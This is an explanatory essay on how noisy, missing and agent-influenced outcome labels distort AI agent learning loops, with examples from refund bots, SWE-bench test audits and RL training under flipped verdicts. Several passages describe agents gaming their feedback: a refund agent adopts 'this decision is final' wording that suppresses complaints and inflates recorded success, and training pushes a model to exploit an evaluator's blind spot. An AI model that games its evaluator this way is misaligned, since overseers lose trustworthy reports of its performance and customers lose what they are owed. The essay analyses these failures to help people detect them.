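# Noisy and self-influenced feedback in agent learning loops

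## What is an agent learning loop, and how can its feedback go wrong?

An agent learning loop is a cycle in which an AI agent acts, something judges the result, and the system stores or changes something in response, which may affect later actions. The agent is usually a large language model connected to tools, so it can search documents, edit files or issue payments as well as write text. Most deployed models do not learn from their work after release, so an agent that solves a difficult case on Monday has to start from scratch if the same case comes back on Tuesday. A learning loop is meant to fix this by using feedback that ordinary operation already produces. That feedback is often wrong or missing, and sometimes it is partly produced by the agent being judged.

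An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. For each request, the agent reads the order record and the shop's policy, then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a person. The helpdesk software marks the ticket a success if the customer doesn't reopen it within seven days.

### Learning while the model stays fixed

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces from a given input. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as these weights plus a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic such as routing and safety limits. Other writers call the scaffold a harness. The agent's behaviour depends on both the weights and the scaffold. If the shop adds one sentence about holiday returns to the text the model reads before each ticket, the agent will handle some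 tickets differently, even though its weights haven't changed.

A retained artifact is anything the loop keeps for later use, such as a remembered fact, a written rule, a file describing a skill, a new tool or a change to the surrounding code. Ren and colleagues distinguish these lasting changes from the temporary state of a single task, such as the conversation so far, which disappears when the task ends. They treat a skill as an update to the agent's own configuration that the agent has named and stored and can reuse.

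Training the weights is the older route. It puts the lesson inside the model, where it can influence every later answer without a lookup. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, list the drawbacks: it requires training infrastructure, new learning may overwrite old abilities, and each update needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. They work for a company that sells a memory system, so they have an interest in the comparison. Some companies train the weights anyway. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose maker retrains the model on users' reactions to its suggestions, in cycles of one and a half to two hours. *ENGRAM* (2026) combines the two routes by moving experience from an external store into the weights. It removes the stored copy only after comparing the updated model without retrieval to the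 original model with retrieval.

Changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to undo. A shop that discovers a bad refund rule can delete the line. But a lesson stored outside the weights has no effect until it appears in the model's input again.

### One ticket through the loop

Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket 35 days after delivery. The shop's ordinary limit is 30 days, but a separate policy page allows 60 for holiday purchases.

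In the *act* step, the agent finds the holiday page, pays the refund and tells the customer. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) formalizes this step. The frozen model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the task, the history so far, a working state and the set of stored skills that a separate "invocation policy" has selected. On this first ticket, the set of skills is empty.

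In the judge step, the helpdesk records a success because the customer has stayed silent for seven days. This record is the outcome label, and whatever produces it is the evaluator. Here, the evaluator is the customer's behaviour plus the seven-day rule. In other loops, it is a test suite, a human reviewer or a second model.

*Store.* The system turns the episode into an artifact. In Tablan and colleagues' design, the same agent reviews the finished conversation together with the verdict and writes one rule in WHEN–THEN form, such as "WHEN the order date falls in the holiday window, THEN apply the 60-day limit." The agent writes nothing to the store until the episode is over, so that a confident mistake mid-conversation does not enter it. A bare verdict of failure leaves the right answer unknown, so the system records only what to avoid. If a correction arrives, such as the action sequence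 that would have resolved the ticket, the system can record what to do.

*Retrieve.* A month later another holiday return arrives. Some systems insert stored lessons into the prompt automatically. In Tablan and colleagues' system, the agent has to call a search tool, so a lesson it never searches for goes unused.

*Act again.* The agent reads the rule and applies the 60-day limit without searching the policy pages. Then the cycle repeats. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) describes this cycle as one in which the model's parameters stay fixed, the memory starts empty, and after each episode an update rule produces the memory for the next one.

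### Where the refund loop breaks

A customer's silence is weak evidence that the agent succeeded. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the helpdesk records a success, and the loop may store the refusal as an approach that worked. The helpdesk can also record a failure when the agent succeeded, for example when a customer who was granted a refund reopens the ticket to ask when the money will arrive. The evaluator's false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes, and its false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it marks as failures.

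Real support software uses rules of this kind. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. This includes customers who leave in frustration, although Fin is meant to hand the case to a person when it detects frustration. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a post on Intercom's community forum, a user asked for a report on people who open a new conversation instead. Zendesk, a competitor, counts an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation finds the bot's reply relevant, but a relevant reply can still leave the customer without the money. Both companies wrote these rules for counting and billing, but a loop that learned from the counts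 would inherit their errors.

Some interactions produce no label. When Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never answers, Intercom records no resolution state. Tablan and colleagues gave their agent perfectly reliable verdicts, but they concede that in deployment such signals "arrive late, missing, or wrong".

A different fault appears when the agent's own behavior changes what the verdicts indicate. Suppose the loop has stored a rule that the agent, when declining a refund, should state that the decision is final and that further messages will not change it. Fewer customers then reopen their tickets. The helpdesk still applies the same seven-day rule, and the agent judges refunds no better than before, but a customer's silence is now weaker evidence that they got what they were owed. This differs from a deliberate change to how results are measured. Zendesk's *Announcing changes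 to AI agent reporting*, for instance, distinguishes "contained" from "verified" resolutions and changes how the resolution rate is calculated. A score can jump on the day of such a change even if the agent stays the same.

The loop can also fail when every label is correct. Suppose the holiday rule is in the store and is accurate and well phrased. The agent may not search for it, or may search with words that bring up something else. Either way there is no invocation, which means the agent loading or calling an artifact. The agent may also load the rule and still apply the 30-day limit. There is then no uptake, which is the extent to which the agent's actions follow an artifact in its context.

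### Noise, bias and missing data

Label errors can be noise or bias, and the two need different treatment. Noise is error that falls randomly across tickets regardless of what the agent did, as when a customer taps the wrong button or forgets to complain. Bias is error that regularly gives one sort of answer a better label than it deserves. When the shop compares two ways of handling refunds, a larger sample averages out the noise but not the bias, so using ten thousand tickets instead of a hundred only makes a biased result look more certain.

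Some of the bias is there before anyone makes a mistake, because the recorded outcome is a stand-in for the thing of interest. For automated decisions, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates the underlying characteristic that matters from the measurable features and outcomes, which it calls imperfect proxies. For example, the shop wants to know whether it treated the customer correctly, but it measures whether the customer came back.

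Missing data do little harm if the gaps are random, but often the system's own decisions cause them. Pagan and colleagues give the standard cases: a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and a hiring algorithm learns about skills only from candidates the firm hired. A refund agent that passes all awkward claims to a person has the same problem, because it collects no labels on how it would have handled them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) extends the point to systems that choose their own tasks or curricula. Such a system affects which of its failures people can observe, even if the evaluator never changes.

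### Feedback that depends on the agent

Feedback is exogenous if its content and accuracy don't depend on the system being judged, and endogenous if they do. Noise, bias and missing data can each be of either kind. A broken "reopen" button produces exogenous bias because it hides dissatisfaction whichever agent is in use. The "this decision is final" message produces endogenous bias, which will grow if the loop keeps selecting for such messages.

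The best-developed mathematics for endogenous data comes from work on prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change what they predict. In its example, a bank rates an applicant as risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a forecast of a clear road attracts enough drivers to congest it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which someone optimises a model and its deployment then shifts the distribution of the data.

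Ordinary supervised learning chooses parameters θ to minimise the average loss on a fixed distribution D of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results from acting on the model with parameters θ. Retraining then means fitting the next model to the data that the last one produced. Each new model can change the data again, so retraining can go on for a long time. They prove that it settles if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, it may never settle.

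A model can stop changing under retraining without performing as well as possible, and a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues makes the difference easy to compute. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that an event has probability ½ + θX, while its true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model fitted to data that no prediction has influenced has θ = 0.2. Refitting after deployment gives 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually converges on μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X = +1, that final model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it generates returns the same model.

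The lowest attainable loss is at a different point, μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. The model at that point predicts 83% for an event that happens 77% of the time. It is less well calibrated than the other model, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated prediction makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

The bank correctly records real defaults, but in an agent loop the recorded label can differ from what happened. If customers learn that the refund agent is generous, more of them send doubtful claims and the mix of tickets changes, which is performative prediction in the original sense. If the agent discourages complaints, the labels become less accurate. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "endogenous drift" for any change in data caused by a system's own earlier decisions.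 It treats performative prediction as the special case with a single deployed model, whereas an agent system may have document stores, tools, policies and evaluation gates all changing together.

Sengupta (2026) gives the broadest description in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. In his "endogenous-loop failure mode", the evolving agent generates the data it learns from, its evaluator, its components and the space of possible changes it searches. The refund agent partly fits this description. Its past decisions shape its tickets, it writes its own rules, and it can adopt only changes it thinks to propose, but its evaluator is still mostly the customer. Other systems go further by letting the agent grade the experience it stores or by training the evaluator alongside the agent. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several systems with jointly trained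 evaluators, including one whose evaluator scores each step and whose step scores must add up to the final outcome.

Sengupta uses the phrase in a limited sense. Most guarantees in learning theory assume that the tasks and the evaluator are fixed independently of the learner. A loop that breaks this assumption loses the guarantee, but the learning may still succeed, as Perdomo and colleagues' convergence result shows it sometimes does. To deal with the lost guarantee, Sengupta accepts each self-modification only if it passes a statistical gate.

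### Flat curves and false rises

Engineers usually check a learning loop by plotting its recorded success rate over time, but any of these faults can leave that line flat. Bad labels can fill the store with good and bad rules whose effects cancel. An evaluator can grow stricter as the agent improves, for instance if customers come to expect quick refunds and start reopening tickets over smaller complaints. A rule that the agent never uses has no effect. An engineer cannot tell from the flat line whether to buy better labels, recheck the evaluator or repair the search tool.

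Faulty labels and shifting evaluators can also raise the recorded success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles 100 refund requests a week and the helpdesk counts a customer's silence as success. The agent gets 60 requests right, and all 60 of those customers stay silent. Ten of the other 40 give up quietly, so the helpdesk records 70 successes. Then the loop adopts the "this decision is final" wording. The agent still gets 60 right, but now 25 of the 40 give up. The false positive rate rises from 25% to 62.5%, and the recorded success rate rises from 70% to 85%. In a preliminary draft, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) call this pattern a "progress mirage", in which the loop reports progress while outcomes in the world stagnate or get worse.

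The success rate on the chart can also rise for less dramatic reasons. If the agent learns to ask a clarifying question whenever a claim looks hard, and many of those customers drop out, the success rate among labelled tickets rises because fewer hard tickets remain in the sample. Noise alone is enough to raise it if the shop tries ten versions of its rules on small batches and keeps the one with the best record, since some of that version's lead will be luck.

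An unused rule can be credited for an increase in score that it did not cause. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a system that assigns the same task outcome to every fact and skill it placed in the model's context, and acknowledges that this does not identify what each one contributed. A rule that the agent read but ignored on an easy ticket therefore gains as much standing as the rule that settled it, and the system becomes more likely to retrieve the ignored rule again. If the outcome was also labeled incorrectly, both the label and the credit assignment are wrong, and checking only one of them will not undo the mistake.

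Darbari and colleagues give a small example of why separate checks can fall short. Two alarms each go off half the time. Under one cause they always go off together, and under another exactly one goes off each time. Someone watching a single alarm sees the same random pattern under either cause, and only someone who records both alarms together can tell the causes apart.

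## How accurate and complete are the outcome labels agents learn from?

The refund shop learns only from whether the customer comes back, which is a weak outcome label. Other deployments have stronger labels, but those labels all have errors and gaps.

A coding agent usually gets its label from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the changed code and return pass or fail within minutes. Tests check only what their author thought of, and they sometimes require details that nobody asked for. For an agent that changes records, the evaluator can compare the final state of the database with a known right answer, as Tablan and colleagues did. The comparison is exact, but it doesn't detect false statements the agent made to the customer, and a mismatch doesn't show which step went wrong.

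A correction from a user or reviewer identifies a mistake and supplies the right answer, but people correct only the mistakes they notice, often long afterward. A lack of feedback is common and takes no effort to collect, but it is hard to interpret. Business results such as repeat orders are closest to what the company wants, but they can take weeks to arrive and depend on prices and competitors as well as on the agent.

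An agent that learns from a plausible business label, such as whether users return, can be rewarded more often for failure than for success. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, analysed logs from 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent that their team operates. The seven-day return rate was 79.1% after a failure and 60.4% after a success, partly because people came back to repeat the request that had failed. With repeated requests excluded, the rates were 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success. The uncertainty intervals overlap, and Ren and Ahn acknowledge that part of the reversal comes from the new definition of a return.

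### Tests that reject correct code

Tests seem the most objective of these labels, and several teams have audited them in detail. Most of the audits concern SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks. Each task gives the agent a real bug report or feature request from a public software project and asks for a code change, called a patch. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent has not seen, taken from the project developers' own change.

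In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from that set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation` that the task description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out.

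The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% is not an estimate for all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for repeated failure.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how strong this selection effect can be. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers use to train models. Two language models examined every check in the tests. Where a check looked unfair, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if such a fix failed the tests, as happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task,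 adding one sentence to the description raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight.

Language models decided whether alternative fixes were reasonable readings of the task, which is a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without knowing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33.

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Tasks that the filter cleared got no deeper review, so any broken tasks it missed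 would raise these figures.

Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, then repaired it together with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That is more than double OpenAI's estimate, but 247 of the 480 had their main defect in the grading scripts or the software environment. Excluding those and a miscellaneous group leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. This agrees only roughly with OpenAI's estimate, because the two teams sorted defects differently. Dan and colleagues had a good test for their repairs to task descriptions. An engineer who had never seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text, and the team accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

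Datacurve found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. This is the closest thing to an outside check, though Datacurve makes a competing benchmark.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also pass wrong solutions, which is harder to spot because people rarely investigate a pass. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers chose tests that cover too little as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's agents did so for 4.1%. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks for this reason. In one of them, the agent had to build a cache, a store for recently used data, but the tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

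Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on their audited tasks and found 26.1% of them wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if running a script showed that it broke something the official fix left intact. Another 37.3% remained undecided, so the true share of wrong patches could be much higher.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged many of them. This standard is stricter than correctness, because a maintainer can turn down working code for its style. The maintainers saw only patches that had passed, so the study cannot measure how often the tests reject good ones. METR assumes that this never happens and calls the assumption fairly reasonable,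 but OpenAI's audit is evidence against it, at least for the harder tasks.

None of these percentages is a false positive or false negative rate. The 55% is a share of tasks, and a task with an unfair test may still accept many correct fixes. The 26.1% is the share of passing patches that are wrong. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of wrong patches the tests caught.

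### Recovering the true success rate

With both error rates in hand, the recorded success rate follows from the true one:

recorded success = (1 − false negative rate) × true success + false positive rate × (1 − true success)

Suppose an evaluator has a false negative rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 20%. If the agent truly succeeds on 60% of tasks, the recorded success rate is 0.85 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 59%. The first term counts the real successes that the evaluator recognises, and the second counts the failures that it lets through. The evaluator looks accurate because 59% is close to the true rate. But if the agent then improves to 70%, the recorded rate rises only to 65.5%, so an improvement of 10 points is recorded as 6.5.

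If 15% of successes are recorded as failures and 20% of failures as successes, each percentage point of true improvement raises the recorded success rate by 1 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.65 points, whatever the agent's starting level. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is about 57%. The recorded rate is too high for agents below that level and too low for agents above it.

Solving the formula for true success gives:

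true success = (recorded success − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

In this example, (65.5% − 20%) ÷ 0.65 gives the true success rate of 70%. This correction fails when the two error rates add up to 100%, because the evaluator then passes good and bad work equally often and its labels carry no information.

The inversion is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the shop believes that its false negative rate is 20% when it is really 15%, it will compute a true success rate of 76% instead of 70%. Dividing by 0.65 also increases the random sampling error by about half. The correction assumes that the error rates stayed constant, but the shop's false positive rate rose once its agent began telling customers that the decision was final. The rates must also apply to the current mix of tasks. In SWE-Gym, the unfair tests were concentrated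 on the hardest tasks, so an agent that moved on to harder work would face a higher false negative rate.

Statistical methods for estimating error rates from the labels themselves are designed for cases where several people label the same items, so that their disagreements reveal who is unreliable. An agent's log usually holds one label per case. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on exam answers whose correctness they already knew. Even when every answer had a correct label, the method misjudged GPT-5.5's accuracy in each subject by 29 percentage points on average, while simple counting with a small statistical adjustment was off by less than one point. With a single label per answer, the method cannot distinguish a weak model with an accurate evaluator from a better model with a harsh one.

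So the rates have to come from cases with trusted verdicts, including both recorded failures and recorded successes. Ren and Ahn did a version of this for their business-analysis agent, whose logs they scanned for failed answers with simple rules. The rules had a precision of 1.00, so every failure they flagged was real, and a recall of 0.33, so they caught a third of the real failures. In the formula's terms, the false negative rate is zero and the false positive rate is 67%. The rules flagged 3.6% of all turns as failures. If the recall holds across the whole log, about 11% of turns actually failed.

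That estimate is uncertain. The trusted verdicts came from another language model, not people, and covered 107 sessions chosen to include many difficult ones. Such rates also don't carry over to other systems. A second rule, which looked for users repeating a request, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.46 on the company's own logs, but only 0.75 and 0.21 on public chat logs.

### When most cases have no label

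Suppose instead that some labels are missing. The shop has reliable labels for 30% of its tickets, and 80% of those tickets were successes, so known successes make up 0.30 × 80% = 24% of all tickets. The true success rate could be anywhere from 24%, if every unlabelled ticket was a failure, to 24% + 70% = 94%, if every one was a success. The data cannot narrow this range without some assumption about the unlabelled tickets, and collecting more tickets of the same kind won't help.

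People usually assume that the labelled tickets are typical, which puts the overall rate of correct treatment at 80%. The shop could check this cheaply by phoning a random sample of the customers it never heard from. If half of them were treated correctly, the overall rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 59%.

Labelled tickets are rarely typical, because whether customers respond depends on what happened to them. Suppose the agent gets 700 of 1,000 tickets right, and one in ten of the correctly treated customers writes back to say thanks, while half of the others complain. The shop then receives 70 thanks and 150 complaints. If it drops the silent tickets, it calculates a success rate of 32% instead of the true 70%. If it counts silence as success, it gets 85%. Silence is informative in this example, since 81% of the silent customers got the right result, compared with 32% of those who wrote.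 In a shop where disappointed customers leave without complaining, dropping the silent tickets can overestimate success instead. If 40% of the correctly treated customers respond and only 10% of the others do, the calculated success rate is 90%.

Yin and colleagues measured this kind of distortion with simulated users. Eighteen models answered multiple-choice exam questions in 20 subjects, and a simulated user replied to each answer in ordinary language. Each user was an expert in three subjects and was told to confirm or correct answers in those subjects and to be less definite in the others. Fixed text rules then converted the replies into positive or negative labels where possible. Depending on the model, only 4.9% to 15.6% of the answers received a label.

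Yin and colleagues then used these labels to estimate each model's accuracy in each subject. Simple counting was off by 14.8 percentage points on average. Correcting all the wrong labels reduced the error only to 11.4 points. Supplying the missing labels as well necessarily brought it to zero, because the count then covered exactly the answers that defined the accuracy being estimated. In this set-up, missing labels therefore caused more of the error than wrong labels did.

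For one of the models, Qwen-Max, the labelled sample was badly misleading. Of its 2,368 valid answers, 78.8% were correct, but only 158 received a label, and just 50.0% of those were correct. The text rules recognised most of the users' corrections but missed many of their confirmations, including 59 replies that contained the words "that was accurate". Users had not been unusually silent. Worst-case bounds like the shop's would put Qwen-Max's accuracy between 3% and 97%, a range too wide to be of much use. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the labelled answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than the full set. A developer who saw only the labelled answers would not know whether they overstated or understated a model's accuracy.

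### Reactions to answers the agent never gave

Some developers deliberately exclude conversations that end in silence. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) describes a system that uses logs from a sales assistant in commercial use to learn written rules for predicting whether a user's next message or action will show that the problem was resolved. Zhao and Jiang excluded conversations that ended in silence when its meaning was unclear. This removes doubtful labels, but they acknowledge that it introduces selection bias, since some of the silent users may have been dissatisfied. The rules therefore describe users who react, and applying them to silent users assumes that both groups judge answers by the same standards.

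The predictions were right more than 75% of the time on a test set with about equal numbers of resolved and unresolved cases. Zhao and Jiang don't disclose how many conversations the test set contained, or report separate error rates for resolved and unresolved cases. If both rates were 25%, an evaluator built on these predictions would show every improvement in the resolution rate at half its true size.

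Even complete logs lack customers' reactions to answers they never received. When a customer complains about a refusal, the log doesn't show how they would have reacted to the partial refund that a new rule would have offered. A developer can rerun a test suite on any new patch, but can't replay the conversation with the same customer to test a new answer. Scoring the new answer with the old reaction assumes the customer would have reacted the same way, even though the original answer helped cause that reaction.

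Zhao and Jiang avoid this problem by leaving the logged answers unchanged. Their loop improves only the prediction rules, which it can check against reactions that actually occurred. The rules can then suggest what makes an answer unsatisfying, such as advice to "adjust the parameter" without a target value. Finding out whether an improved answer satisfies anyone would still require human judgement or a live trial, and they used neither.

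### A verdict compared with a correction

Labels also differ in how much information they contain. Tablan and colleagues compared two levels of feedback on the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. After each conversation, one version of their agent was told only whether it had succeeded or failed. After each failure, a second version was also given the sequence of actions that would have solved the task. A control agent had no memory. All three could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents.

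Each version attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. The memory started empty and carried over between rounds. Tablan and colleagues ran all three versions with Mistral Large, a model that companies can host themselves, and two with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

| Feedback | Mistral Large: attempts that succeeded | Mistral Large: tasks solved at least once | Claude Sonnet 5: attempts that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 5: tasks solved at least once |
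|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | not run | not run |
| Success or failure, plus corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With Mistral Large, the bare verdict added 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2) and the corrections added 10.6 (5.7 to 15.7). Most of the difference came from the 84 tasks that the control agent never solved. Corrections led to a success on 22 of these tasks. Bare verdicts, which after a failure show only what to avoid, led to a success on 5. However, after solving a task, the verdict-only version solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the version with corrections.

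Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once, so the intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not variation between runs. The agent also attempted the same 97 tasks in every round. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first attempts went no better than the control agent's. The experiment therefore shows that feedback helps when the agent repeats a task, but it provides no evidence that the lessons help with different tasks. Tablan and colleagues argue that the store holds more than memorised answers, because Mistral Large reached 28.9% when it read the lessons that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected. However, those lessons came from the same tasks.

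The formula shows roughly how much depends on the experiment's feedback being error-free. At Mistral Large's starting success rate of 6.4%, an evaluator with the error rates used above, 15% and 20%, would record a success on 24% of attempts. Fewer than one in four of those successes would be real, so an agent that stored them all would be storing mostly failures. If the agent succeeded 70% of the time, 91% of the successes recorded by the same evaluator would be real.

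## How much label error can learning tolerate?

A model can learn from labels that are often wrong, as long as the evaluator passes right answers more often than wrong ones and its mistakes don't favour particular answers. Most of the evidence comes from training that changes a model's weights, where researchers can flip a known share of the labels and measure the effect. This evidence applies only partly to agents that keep their weights fixed and edit prompts or memories.

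In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and an automatic evaluator, such as a test suite, gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Training repeats these steps over thousands of problems.

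### The reward gap between right and wrong answers

Suppose that the evaluator fails 30% of right answers and passes 20% of wrong ones, whatever the particular answer looks like. Right answers then earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers earn 0.2. With a perfect evaluator they would earn 1 and 0, so the errors have cut the gap between them from 1 to 0.5. In general:

average reward of a right answer = 1 − false negative rate

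average reward of a wrong answer = false positive rate

J = the gap between them = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the factor by which label errors shrink a recorded improvement. The 0.2 reward that even wrong answers earn does no harm by itself, because the algorithm compares each reward with the average.

Learning slows as J falls towards zero. At zero, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness from the rewards. Below zero, wrong answers get a higher average reward, and training makes the model worse.

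A smaller gap is also harder to detect among random variation. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if the gap halves, measuring it with the same relative precision takes about four times as many answers. This assumes that the variance of the rewards stays about the same, as it does when half of the model's answers are right (0.25 without the label errors and 0.2475 with them). If 90% are right, the label errors raise the variance from 0.09 to about 0.23, and the measurement takes about ten times as many answers.

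Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, normalises the rewards for each group of answers to one problem by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the normalised gap between right and wrong answers is then J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The same evaluator slows a good model more than a middling one. When half of the answers are right, the gap falls from 2 to about 1, in line with J. When 90% are right, it falls from 3.3 to about 1.05, less than a third of its original size.

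Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. Their estimate reflects average progress per step, whereas the fourfold figure is the increase in answers needed to make a step's direction equally reliable.

All of this assumes that the evaluator's error rate depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose the evaluator passes every wrong answer of one type but catches most others, so that its overall false positive rate is still 20%. J is still 0.5, but wrong answers of that type receive an average reward of 1.0, while right answers receive 0.7. Training will then push the model to exploit this error by giving wrong answers of that type. The model must also produce some right answers at the start, or training will have none to reinforce.

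### Experiments with flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each answer with tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives the average over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

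| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order. At J = 0.7 the model made 73% of the gain it made with clean labels, at J = 0 it barely changed, and at J = −0.1 it collapsed. The collapse may be exaggerated. As the model got worse, it may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit. Those answers would have received a reward of zero even if they were heading toward a correct solution, which would have lowered J further.

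With J fixed at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests why. When only 13% of answers are right, an evaluator with a 70% false positive rate and no false negatives rewards about 74% of all answers, most of them wrong. One with a 70% false negative rate and no false positives rewards only 4%, all of them right. The normalised gap is about 0.7 for the first evaluator and 1.6 for the second. However, the formula assumes large groups. With the eight answers per group used here, the second evaluator would reward no answers in many groups, and the model would learn nothing from them.

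Rad and colleagues link this result to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the opposite, that false negatives slow learning more than false positives once nearly all answers are right. The finding should therefore not be extended to models that already succeed most of the time.

The paper's title refers to a further claim, that noise affects how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. The experiment can't confirm this, because all the runs stopped after 1,410 steps. In the theory, the claim also fails when developers add a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep the model close to its starting point. Training then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model ends up closer to where it began, and longer training doesn't change that.

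Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even less damage from moderate noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that all its verdicts would be inverted. With clean labels, the model's average score was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The average stayed within one percentage point of this at every inversion rate they tried up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%.

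These are averages over three to six runs on only 90 validation problems. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% label error runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a somewhat larger loss is possible. The best score in each run averaged 8 points lower than with clean labels at 40% error and 30 points lower at 50%.

Even at a 50% error rate, where J is zero, the best score averaged 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues also penalised answers that lacked a properly marked code block, and they applied this penalty without error. Some of the improvement in every run may therefore come from learning the format, which would make training look more tolerant of wrong verdicts than it is.

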